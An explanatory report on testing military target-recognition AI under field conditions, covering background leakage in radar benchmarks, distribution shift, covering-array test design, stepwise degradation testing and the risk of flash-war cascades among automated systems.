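# Testing military AI for noisy field conditions and for flash-crash-like cascades

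## Clean test scores, field conditions and fast automated reactions

Armed forces use AI to find military objects in sensor data, to rank them as targets and, in some weapons, to fire at them. Before such a system is fielded, its developers measure its accuracy, usually on clear images with reliable labels. In the field, it has to work despite fog, jamming, unfamiliar terrain, outdated records and enemies who hide real equipment and set up decoys. Testing for field conditions measures how much accuracy the system loses under these conditions. A separate risk is that when automated systems react to one another within seconds, a bad response may spread before anyone can stop it, as has happened among trading algorithms on stock markets.

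### How developers train and score a recognition model

Target recognition software finds and classifies military objects in images, radar, sonar or other sensor data. Much of the open research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), in which an aircraft or satellite combines echoes gathered along its path into a picture of the ground, by day or night and in nearly any weather. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical design to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. In this design, a fast first pass discards ground that plainly holds no target, a slower pass separates the remaining candidates from natural clutter, and a classifier then names the type of vehicle, ship or aircraft. An object discarded in the first pass never reaches the classifier, so a system can score high on classification and still miss many targets.

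The classifier is now a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers. People label images with the right answers. A training algorithm runs the images through the network, compares the outputs with the labels and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, over many passes. A large network can nearly memorise its training images, so its accuracy on them doesn't predict its accuracy on new ones. Developers therefore hold back two batches of images. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the network and save the test set for the end. The two sets have to stay separate because the best validation score is partly due to luck.

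*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) follows this routine. Shaya took a network already trained on ordinary photographs, set aside a tenth of the radar training images for validation, and trained the network on the rest. Shaya then kept the version that did best on the validation images and used each test set once. Every result is an average over three runs.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It has to be compared with guessing, which would be right 10% of the time with ten vehicle types and 2.5% with forty. For finding targets, testers also report the detection rate (the share of real targets found), the false-alarm rate (the share of other objects wrongly flagged) and precision (the share of flagged objects that are real targets).

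A held-out test score estimates a model's average accuracy on examples drawn from the test distribution. Each example pairs an input x, such as an image, with its correct label y, and the joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting each pair. The score estimates field accuracy only if the field supplies pairs in much the same proportions as the test. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption and note that developers often make it.

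If the assumption holds, the margin of error can be calculated. For a measured accuracy a on n independent images, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). A score of 95% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the true figure very probably lies between 93.6% and 96.4%. This margin covers only random variation in the sample of images, not a change of weather or terrain. A larger test set from the same place narrows the margin but doesn't correct the error such a change introduces.

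Radar recognition networks can score far lower in scenes unlike those they were trained on. For decades the standard benchmark was MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles, on which current networks score about 99%. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, built a larger set with forty types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. With the images split at random into training and test sets, their two best networks scored 96.0% and 96.4%. When the same two networks were trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested in urban, factory and woodland scenes, they scored 16.5% and 19.5%.

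Shaya repeated the change of scene and also blanked out parts of each image to see what the network relied on. Each row below gives the result for a network trained and tested on the same kind of input.

| What the network received | Held-out images, training scenes | Images from new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

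Even with no vehicle in view, the network named the right one three times out of four, because the ground around each vehicle gave it away. On new ground that clue was useless, and it lowered accuracy when the network had the whole image. Removing the background raised accuracy by only eight points, so background clues explain only part of the fall. Liu and colleagues point to buildings and trees as another cause, because they hide parts of a vehicle and add their own echoes.

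This is a harsh test, and it used civilian vehicles. Few developers would knowingly train on two plain scenes for use in cities. The cluttered scenes are also readable, since networks trained on all five scenes did well on them. But that result probably overstates the networks' ability. As Shaya points out, images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, and a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. Anyone judging a recognition score should therefore ask how the testers separated the test images from the training images, because a random split is a poor test of a system that will be used somewhere new.

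### Distribution shift: fog, rare targets and converted buildings

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians describe its common forms by splitting the joint distribution of inputs (x) and correct labels (y) into parts. The term p(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y) is how often each label is correct, regardless of the input. The term p(y|x), "the probability of y given x", is how likely each label is to be correct for a given input.

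Fog is a case of covariate shift, in which p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. Images lose contrast and edges blur, but the correct label for a tank is still "tank". A model can fail anyway because it has learned the relation between images and labels only for the kinds of images it was trained on, and it may extrapolate badly to others. Hodge and colleagues add other causes, including vibrating sensor mounts and the use at night of a camera model trained by day. In radar, the viewing angle matters too. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives the example of a higher vantage point, which shortens the shadows that targets cast. Some systems have the problem from the start, because real radar images are scarce and developers may train on simulated ones. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) warns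 that such models generalise poorly to real measurements.

Label shift is a change in p(y) while each class of object looks the same as before. The military case is a test set full of targets and a battlefield nearly empty of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flags 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 5% of lorries. On a test set of 500 launchers and 500 lorries it raises 475 true alarms and 25 false ones, so its precision is 95%. Now let it scan 10,000 vehicles of which 100 are launchers. It raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, and precision drops to 16%. Overall accuracy is 95% both times! A tester who reports accuracy alone will not notice that five alarms in six are now wrong. This kind of shift is at least cheap to allow for, since anyone with a fair guess at the proportion of targets in the field can redo the sum. (Hodge and colleagues also illustrate label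 shift with a class that was absent from training, such as a new type of vehicle. Arithmetic does not help there.)

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. For example, when a barracks becomes a school, the building looks the same from above, but last year's label is now wrong. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the girls' school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile struck in February 2026 had once been part of a military base. A single case like this is more naturally called stale data, meaning a record that was correct when it was made but no longer describes the world. If an enemy converts many such buildings, or parks convincing decoys where launchers used to stand, the relation between appearance and label has changed. Better cameras don't fix this, and neither do monitors that check only the inputs, because the inputs look normal.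 The fix requires collecting new information about what is at these sites.

Real deployments mix these forms. A force that moves to a new theatre in winter may simultaneously face different light, a different proportion of targets, and buildings whose uses it does not know. Testers still benefit from separating these changes because each requires different evidence. The change in light requires labelled images from bad weather, the change in proportion requires an estimate of how rare targets are, and the unfamiliar buildings require up-to-date ground truth.

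### Where the models sit

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The same recognition model can be used in either. The two systems differ in whether a person with the time and information to disagree reviews the model's output before a weapon is fired.

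The main example of decision support is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a software platform owned by the US government and built by the data company Palantir. It is distinct from Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon founded in 2017, which has produced recognition models that label objects in drone and satellite imagery. Commanders and analysts use the platform to work with those labels and much other information. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the platform combines drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The version used by US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Possible targets appear on the screen in yellow boxes, and analysts are supposed to review and confirm the labels. The software then proposes aircraft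 or other assets for a strike and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the attack and watch its effects from the same screen. In late 2024 the platform also gained a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since moved to replace. Klare writes that commanders can use the model to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance.

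Officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

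Those two numbers measure output, so they don't help anyone judge how often a label on the screen was wrong. Harper reports more than 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, and NATO (2026) says its own version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes new uses in logistics, supply and budgeting. Each new use brings data that earlier tests may not have covered.

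A strike in Syria shows that a recognition model's contribution can be small but have serious consequences. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the strike from a recent book on Project Maven. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home; the US military rejected his claim. On this account, the software was correct that there was a vehicle, so a test of the model alone would have found no fault. The disputed step was a person's inference that the vehicle was a threat.

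Some defensive weapons must fire too quickly for that step. Ships carry guns and missiles to shoot down incoming missiles. The crew may have only seconds of warning, so several of these weapons have an automatic mode that detects, tracks and fires on anything that meets preset criteria. The crew decides beforehand when to switch the mode on, and can switch it off.

Pilots fly many drones through a video link. Others carry recognition software that can keep tracking a chosen target after jamming cuts the link. A drone that searches for its own target and attacks it is an autonomous weapon by the definition above. Jamming is a field condition that can degrade the drone's data and remove the human check at the same time.

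### Flash crashes and flash wars

A flash crash is a very fast fall in market prices that is driven largely by automated trading and soon partly or wholly reverses. The best-known one occurred in US markets on 6 May 2010. One program's sale lowers the price, which triggers other programs to sell. Exchanges guard against this with circuit breakers, rules that halt or slow automated action when a preset limit is crossed.

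In a flash war, interacting military systems would escalate a conflict faster than people could intervene. No flash war has happened. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares flash wars to flash crashes in markets and observes that battlefields have no circuit breakers.

Noisy field conditions can make a system misread its input. If the system acts on that error, other automated systems may respond to the action, whatever the reason for it. Suppose a coastal battery in automatic mode mistakes a flock of birds for a drone attack and fires. The neighbouring country's sensors correctly detect a launch, and if its software automatically returns fire, the battery's error has led to an exchange of fire between the two countries.

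Misreadings and cascades can occur separately. A model may label a tractor as a launcher and an officer may approve the strike, with terrible results but no cascade, because no other automated system was reacting to the model's output. Two air-defence networks may also raise their readiness in response to each other until one fires, even though both classify the other's moves correctly and work exactly as designed. Testers can check for misreadings one system at a time if they have labelled data from bad conditions. To find a cascade, they have to run several systems, or simulations of them, together, because each system may work correctly on its own.

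A cascade can also cause misreadings, even if it began with accurate readings, because a burst of launches, evasive manoeuvres and jamming fills the sensors on every side with data unlike anything in the test sets.

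## Stating the field conditions and checking the data against them

Testers should begin by writing down the operating conditions, which are the combinations of sensor, target, surroundings and enemy behaviour in which the system has to work. They should do this before they see any score, because once a developer has reported 97%, it's tempting to base the description of the intended use on whatever the test images happened to contain, for example by describing a model tested on tanks in dry fields as a model for "open terrain".

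A claim about a system's performance is incomplete unless it states the conditions it applies to. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) argues this for self-driving cars. Developers of these cars define an operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, weather and traffic in which the car may drive itself. A good safety record within that domain doesn't support conclusions about safety outside it without further evidence. Companies testing self-driving cars in California reported how often the automated driving disengaged. These figures don't reliably rank the companies, because each company chose its own routes and a low count may only reflect easy roads. A weapons developer who picks the test site could likewise get good results by choosing easy conditions.

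### The list of conditions

For target recognition, the list starts with the sensor: its type, its distance from the target and, for a sensor in the air, its depression angle, which is how steeply it looks down. Angle needs fine steps. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR, the radar set with forty types of civilian vehicle, using some depression angles and testing at others. The number of training images stayed the same throughout. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. A list that describes angles only as "high" or "low" is too coarse to catch losses like these. (A new viewing angle also helped to defeat a US Air Force model for finding missiles.)

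Weather, light and background come next, and their importance depends on the sensor. Fog that blocks a camera's view barely affects most radars. Conditions can also interact. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of a camera trained in desert glare that misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning.

Targets vary too. Crews turn turrets, open hatches and weld on extra armour, and some vehicles on a battlefield are wrecks. The list should state whether a burnt-out tank counts as a target. Otherwise two people may label the same image differently, with no rule to decide which label is correct.

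The enemy also shapes field conditions by using camouflage, decoys and jamming, and may feed a system false signals. The last condition to state is the age of the reference data, such as maps, site records and stored images of known vehicles.

Each entry should have measurable limits, such as visibility in metres instead of "poor visibility", and an estimate of how common the condition is. It should also state whether the system must work in that condition or users must switch it off. Commanders need to know the switch-off conditions as much as the others, because someone has to make sure that nobody uses the system in them.

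### Covering the combinations

Suppose that testers keep six factors and give each four levels. This is an invented example for a recognition system on a drone:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Depression angle | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| Range | under 2 km, 2–5 km, 5–10 km, over 10 km |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Background | open ground, woodland, town, industrial site |
| Target | as built, extra armour, damaged, under netting |
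| Jamming | none, weak, strong, intermittent |

There are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Testing every one with 100 images would take more than 400,000 images for each type of vehicle, which is impractical.

Software testers shorten such lists by picking a small set of tests in which every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of each other factor. NIST, the US standards agency, and others call such a set a covering array. Six factors form 15 pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, so the set must cover 240 combinations. One test covers 15 of them, one for each pair, so the set needs at least 240/15 = 16 tests. Sixteen would be enough only if no combination appeared twice, which is possible with five four-level factors but not with six.

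*Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists a set of 24 tests that covers every pair for twelve four-level factors. Deleting any six columns leaves a set that still covers every pair for the other six factors, so the smallest set for six factors has between 17 and 24 tests. About 20 is a fair number to plan with.

Twenty tests cover half a percent of the combinations, and they mainly miss failures that occur only when three factors combine. A model might cope with fog in woodland, with netting in woodland and with netting in fog, yet fail on a netted vehicle in a foggy wood. There are 1,280 such triples here, and 20 tests can cover at most 400 of them. Covering them all takes at least 64 tests. The smallest set that Colbourn and colleagues found for covering every combination of four factors has 340 tests.

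Pairwise testing also suits software better than it suits recognition models. A programming bug often appears every time its conditions occur, so one run will reveal it. A recognition model is right some fraction of the time, so each of the 20 tests has to be a batch of images taken under the same conditions. (How many trials are enough depends on the decision that they have to support.)

Testers also can't identify the cause of a failure from 20 scores. If the model does badly in one test, any of the 15 pairs of conditions present may be to blame. Estimating the separate effect of every level and every pair would require fitting 154 numbers, which takes at least 154 different tests. *Informing the Warfighter*, an article in the statistics magazine CHANCE, makes a similar criticism of older US defence tests, which typically had too few combinations to estimate how factors interact. It adds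 that testers can't control many of the conditions in operational tests, including the weather and the people using the system. Testers should at least record these conditions as they occur.

A sensible plan therefore includes a pairwise set of tests and combinations that experienced operators consider dangerous, and it repeats tests whose scores look odd. It still can't cover factors that nobody listed.

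### What MSTAR scores measure

Once testers have written down the field conditions, they can compare the data with them. The MSTAR radar images, the old standard benchmark, show why this matters. DARPA, the US military research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded their collection. According to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), the images cover ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer, seen from all sides at a resolution of one foot.

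Researchers use the set under either standard or extended operating conditions. Under standard conditions, the test images show the same individual vehicles in the same configuration as the training images. Shaya gives the depression angles as 17° for the training images and 15° for the test images. Extended conditions add larger changes of angle, movable parts in new positions and different versions of a vehicle, but they don't include a change of background.

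The well-known scores of about 99% come from the standard conditions, where a network only has to recognise vehicles it has already seen, viewed from an angle two degrees lower. The network may not even be using the vehicle to do this. According to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), all the images of one type of vehicle often share the same background. If each type has its own pattern of echoes from ground and vegetation, which radar engineers call clutter, the clutter is enough to identify the type.

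Shaya recounts that Schumacher and colleagues warned of this in 2004 and 2005, after finding that several recognition methods owed their high scores to clutter shared between training and test images. Shaya repeated the check with a modern network, blanking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image to leave a frame 16 pixels wide with no vehicle in it. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) points out that because the clutter in the training and test sets matches, a network that overfits to it loses little accuracy under the benchmark's standard conditions.

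Shaya's network was given only frames, so it had to rely on clutter. The vehicle alone is also enough to reach 98.5%, so the result doesn't show that the usual 99% comes mostly from clutter. To learn what an ordinary network relies on, researchers have to train it on whole images and then alter the test images. Belloni and colleagues, cited by Shaya, did this and found that removing the clutter cut accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as low as hiding the vehicle did (27%). But the network had not been trained on images without clutter, and part of that fall may have come from the images being unfamiliar. Geng and colleagues, also cited by Shaya, put different clutter around the vehicles, so that the test images still looked like radar images. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. That is probably the fairest estimate of the three, and it means that a near-perfect network can lose about 40 percentage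 points because a vehicle is standing on different ground.

Lecturers often make this point with a story about an army that trained a network to spot tanks. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably a legend, since the details change from one telling to the next and nobody seems to have produced the original experiment. MSTAR is better evidence because researchers can obtain the images and repeat the test.

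Newer data and larger models haven't removed the problem. ATRNet-STAR covers five kinds of scene, yet on its standard random split Shaya's network scored 63.3% with the vehicle blanked out, against 2.5% for guessing. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 4 to 6 points higher than the ordinary network with the vehicles removed, but about the same on whole images. This was only one pretrained model with one training recipe, but a buyer comparing the two networks' benchmark scores would not have seen the difference.

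### Auditing the data

An audit starts by establishing which sensor collected the data, at which sites and on which dates, in how many separate runs, and how the data has been processed since. Shaya could not explain why the vehicles in MSTAR can be identified from their backgrounds, because the collection details are not public. A defence ministry buying a system can require those details in the contract.

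Even the number of images needs checking. The ATRNet-STAR paper reports 194,324, but Shaya found that this total counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. He used the 97,375 images in the public release that are in one of those systems. If a developer mixed both versions and split them at random, many test images would also be in the training set in the other coordinate system.

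Auditors should look at the recordings as well as the paperwork, because a data set can have the right sites, seasons and targets on paper and still be too poor for a model to learn from. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku, reports a study of sonar images in which a recognition model failed because the sensor data were poor. Vasankari, a former naval officer, concludes that data limit military AI more than algorithms do.

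Next, auditors ask who labelled the images and how those people knew what the images showed. The MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR teams knew which vehicle they were imaging, but analysts who label pictures of enemy territory usually have only the picture. If they mislabel 5% of the objects at random, even a perfect model will score only 95%. It is worse if they always mistake the same decoy for a launcher, because the model learns the mistake from the training labels and can score up to 100% on test labels that contain the same mistake. More images labelled by the same analysts won't reveal this, so someone has to check a sample of the labels another way, such as with a different sensor or a visit to the site.

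Auditors next check whether the training and test images share a site, a collection run or an individual vehicle. If they do, the test set contains clues from training that won't be present in the field, a problem called leakage. The remedy is to put each run or site entirely in either the training set or the test set.

Underwater acoustics has the same problem. Qian, An and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition*, study software that identifies the type of an underwater signal. They point out that earlier researchers often trained and tested within a single sea trial. Recordings from one trial share the same stretch of water, season and equipment. That is enough to show that a method can work, but a navy listening for an unknown transmitter will seldom have earlier recordings from the place where it is listening.

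Qian and colleagues trained their model on simulated signals and tested each kind of change separately. The model scored 95.3% on new signals of the kind it had trained on. It averaged 74.6% on simulated signals with more noise, unfamiliar water or unfamiliar transmission settings. They also tested it on recordings from two real sea trials, one in March and one in November, neither of which was used in training. It scored 91.1% and 94.9%, while the best rival models scored about 75% and 72%.

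Here the model did better in the real sea than under the simulated changes. One likely reason is that the simulated tests included signals weaker than the noise. The result is also weak evidence about other waters, since the simulations used conditions from the South China Sea and both trials took place there. But each condition had its own score, so a reader can see where the model is weak, which an overall average would have hidden.

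Auditors won't find every leak from paperwork, so they should also run controls. Shaya recommends training one extra network on backgrounds alone and another on targets alone, and reporting both scores beside the main one. If the targets are not centred, a third network should be given only the blank square's position in the image. On ATRNet-STAR, a network given only this position scored 5.2%, about twice the rate of guessing, so the position also leaks a little information.

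### Finding what is missing

The last step of the audit is to compare the data with the list of conditions and count the images in each cell, separately for each type of target. For example, ATRNet-STAR has woodland images, but they show only 11 of its 40 vehicle types, which auditors would miss if they checked only whether the dataset included woodland.

Partial gaps can do more harm than complete ones. Shaya imitated a reference library, the set of labelled images that a recognition system learns from, in which thirty types of vehicle had images at the test angle and ten did not. Every type had the same total number of images. The table gives the results for the ten types without images at that angle, and each of the forty types took a turn in that group.

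| Gap between training and test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy when the other thirty types have them | Share of images mistaken for one of the thirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

At the widest gap, filling in the library for most vehicles cut accuracy on the rest by more than half. Shaya's explanation is that every training image from that angle showed one of the thirty types, so the network learns to classify anything seen from there as one of them. Accuracy on the thirty types was 69% to 86%, so a user would think the system worked well at that angle.

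In a war, the missing types are likely to be the enemy's newest equipment, or civilian vehicles that nobody thought to include. A system with this flaw would label them as familiar vehicles. Shaya suggests a simple safeguard. The system always has the angle of its own image, so it can look up the nearest angle in the library for each type and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large. The same check would work for any other condition the system can measure, such as range, but not for one it can't measure, such as a new kind of netting.

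### Failures that nobody listed

Holland Michel (2021) gives reason to doubt how much any list of field conditions can catch. In *Known Unknowns*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, he argues that an autonomous system works as intended only if the data it collects are complete, accurate, relevant and consistent with the data used to develop and test it. In war, harsh surroundings and enemies who feed the system false data repeatedly prevent it from meeting those requirements. He expects failures that are certain to happen but impossible to predict in detail, which he calls "known unknowns".

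In its article about the study, Popular Science describes an October 2020 demonstration in which an executive of a military sensor company said a targeting algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the algorithm marked a person walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets. One demonstration can't show how often this happened, but it does show the gap between a claim and the conditions of use. The claim, which might have been true, was about two kinds of vehicle, while the car park also contained people and trees.

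Holland Michel told Popular Science that soldiers acting on a faulty assessment wouldn't necessarily know it was faulty and might have no time to check. If testers have seen a camera confuse trees with people, they can warn its users to look out for that error. Popular Science contrasts this with an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for a group of people. If no test had included radiators, the sensor's users would have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting.

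In UNIDIR (2021), the institute's announcement of the study, Holland Michel calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong. Schumacher and colleagues foresaw the clutter problem in MSTAR two decades ago, and anyone who had listed "people on foot" as a condition would have tested for the error in the car park. A patient tester could have found many of the failures that surprise users. Testers will still miss some, and no audit can determine how many.

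### Better data and its limits

When the audit finds gaps, more data can fill them, but the design of the collection matters as much as its size. Each type of vehicle should appear on every kind of ground, so that the model can't infer the type from the ground, and a separate team should gather the test images at another site. This is expensive, and enemy vehicles are hard to obtain.

When training images are scarce, spreading them across more conditions can even lower accuracy. Shaya gave each network 230 images per type of vehicle. A network trained only on images taken at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°. When half of the images came from 15° instead, the score was 63.9%, because fewer images came from the more useful 30° angle. He warns that this may not hold with much more data. More images from a poor sensor, like the one in Vasankari's sonar study, are unlikely to help much, however many are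 added.

Synthetic images are cheaper. A simulator can render an enemy vehicle that nobody has captured, in any weather and from every angle. Qian and colleagues' sea trials are good evidence that training on simulated data can carry over to real recordings. But the team had sound-speed measurements from the region and recordings of real sea noise to build on, and a simulator contains only the effects that its builders thought to include. Vasankari reports that a lack of realistic simulators makes it harder to move military programs that learn by trial and error into the real world. Synthetic data are therefore safer for training than for testing. If one simulator produces both the training and the test images, both sets will have the same omissions, just as MSTAR's training and test images show the same grass.

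An easier method is to cut real vehicles out of their images and paste them onto other backgrounds, so that a vehicle is no longer tied to the ground it was photographed on. The pasted vehicle may keep a shadow that is wrong for the new background. Shaya lists this method among those that researchers still have to compare under a real change of scene.

Battlefield recordings have the realism that the other remedies lack. Ukraine's forces have gathered a lot of drone video since 2022, with smoke, wrecks, netting and improvised armour that no test range would reproduce. But the crews recorded it in order to fight, and Lin and colleagues warn that such operational data depend on which events get logged. Jamming that cuts a drone's video link also cuts the recording, so the worst conditions may be the least recorded. Nobody can visit most of the targets to confirm the labels. Video from small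 drones is also of little use for training a satellite radar model, and a navy in the Pacific will meet few of the conditions of a land war in Eastern Europe.

Battlefield data also become outdated quickly, because the enemy changes its netting, armour and decoys in response to the drones. Developers can train a model on older footage, and testers can then score it on each later month's footage in turn to see how quickly its accuracy falls and how often it needs retraining.

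## Measuring how performance falls as conditions worsen

Suppose a recognition model is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 30% of the time in bad weather. If 95% of the test images show clear weather, its overall score is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%. In a theatre where the weather is bad half the time, the same model is right only 60% of the time. The overall score is an average of the accuracy in each condition, weighted by the share of images from that condition that the test's designers chose to include.

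The weights can also change which of two models looks better. A hypothetical rival that is right 84% of the time in clear weather and 70% in bad weather would score 83% on the mostly clear test set, below the first model. In the theatre with bad weather half the time, it would score 77%, well above the first model. The rival is the better choice wherever bad weather makes up more than about 13% of the images, so a buyer who compared only the two overall test scores would choose the wrong model for those places.

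A mostly clear test set also gives a poor estimate of accuracy in bad weather. If only 50 of 1,000 images show bad weather and the model gets 30% of those right, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or 6.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 43%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side takes about 320 independent images of bad weather. Frames from a single drone flight are not independent, so 320 of them provide much less information. Testers should therefore collect enough images in every condition and report accuracy for each one, so that users can weight the results by how common each condition is in their own theatre.

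### Degrading the inputs in steps

Labelled images of bad weather are scarce, so testers usually begin by making some. They take clean, reliably labelled test images, apply one kind of degradation at several strengths, and run the model on each version. The labels stay correct and the underlying images are the same throughout, so a fall in accuracy comes from the degradation and not from a harder sample of vehicles.

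Computer-vision researchers have long used ordinary photographs to measure how performance falls as conditions worsen. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes an early benchmark, ImageNet-C, for which Hendrycks and Dietterich prepared 75 corruptions of photographs, including noise, blur, weather and digital distortion. A companion set, ImageNet-P, contains sequences in which an image gradually changes, for example by tilting or growing brighter. These sets let researchers compare networks on equal terms, but their general-purpose corruptions don't reproduce what a particular sensor records in the field.

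Fog, for example, reduces an object's contrast exponentially with distance. Visibility is roughly the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast, so in fog with visibility V, an object at distance d keeps a fraction 0.05^(d/V). If visibility is 1 km, a lorry 100 m away keeps 74% of its contrast and a lorry 500 m away keeps 22%. A filter that whitens the whole picture equally must be wrong for at least one of them. To simulate fog properly, testers need the distance to each part of the scene. They can then state each fog's strength in metres of visibility, to match the list of field conditions.

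Testers should also add each kind of damage in the order it occurs in the field. In a drone's camera, the lens blurs the image, the sensor adds noise, and compression damages the picture last, when the drone transmits it. If testers add the noise before the blur, the blur smooths away some of the noise and the test becomes too easy. For radar, they should add jamming to the raw echoes before the software forms a picture, because that processing changes what the jamming looks like.

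Testers should degrade the images in steps, from a clean image to one in which nobody could recognise the vehicle. The pattern of the fall in accuracy matters as much as the average accuracy. One model may lose five points at every step, while another stays at 95% for five steps and drops to 20% at the sixth. A unit can use the second model safely if it can measure visibility and switch the system off in time, so testers should add finer steps around the drop to find where it begins. The level of visibility at which accuracy falls below the user's minimum is the threshold for switching the system off.

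Testers should also report missed targets and false alarms separately at every strength of degradation, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. In thick fog, one model may stop flagging anything and so miss real targets, while another goes on flagging and mistakes haystacks for launchers, which may get a farmer killed.

### Comparing the model with people and with a simple method

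A model can lose accuracy because the degraded images contain too little information or because it fails to use the information they contain. Testers can separate these causes by giving the same images to trained analysts. If the model's accuracy falls to 30% and the analysts' does too, more training data probably won't help much and the unit needs a different sensor. If the analysts stay at 80%, the images contain enough information and the model is failing to use it. The comparison is fair only if the analysts choose from the same labels as the model. Testers should also record how long the analysts take, since an analyst who needs ten minutes per image can't replace a system that has to answer in a second.

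Another useful reference is a simple automated method, such as an older algorithm or a very small network, which the model should be able to beat. This comparison also guards against the common mistake of praising a model just because it loses little accuracy in poor conditions, since a program that guesses at random loses none in fog.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, measure stability and quality separately. Stability is how well a model keeps up its performance when conditions change, and quality is how well it performs compared with a simple method. They tested software that predicts the paths of road users for self-driving cars. From about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes, they made three test sets, each time holding out about 15% at one extreme rather than splitting the scenes at random. The first set had the most irrelevant traffic, and they then erased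 that traffic to see whether the predictions changed. The second had the most safety-critical scenes, and the third had the road layouts that differed most clearly from the rest. Each time, they trained four well-known models on the remaining scenes, along with a naive model that received only a vehicle's own past path, without the map or the other traffic.

Both scores divide a reference's error by the model's error, so a score above 1 means the model did better than the reference. For quality, the reference is the naive model trained and tested on the same scenes. For stability, it is the model itself, trained and tested on a random split. The team calculate the ratio once on familiar scenes and once on held-out scenes, then take the square root of the product. They average the results over five measures of error and the three kinds of shift.

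The safety-critical scenes show why both scores are needed. One measure of error is the distance between a vehicle's true final position and the closest of six predictions. The naive model's error rose by 3%, from 10.96 m on familiar scenes to 11.29 m on held-out ones, while the error of a model called Wayformer rose by 11%, from 2.11 m to 2.36 m. The naive model's error grew by a smaller percentage, but on held-out scenes it was still almost five times as large as Wayformer's. On this measure, Wayformer's quality score is √(10.96/2.11 × 11.29/2.36), or about 5.

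Averaged over all the measures and all three shifts, the scores are:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model has the lowest quality in the table but loses the least performance as conditions worsen, so a buyer who compared products only by performance lost would choose it.

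The naive model also helps show whether a condition is hard or just unfamiliar. Its final-position error was nearly 5% lower on the unusual road layouts than on familiar ones, because the unusual roads were mostly long and straight. The other four models' errors rose by 8% to 37%. The unusual roads were probably no harder to predict, so these four models most likely did worse because they had not trained on such layouts.

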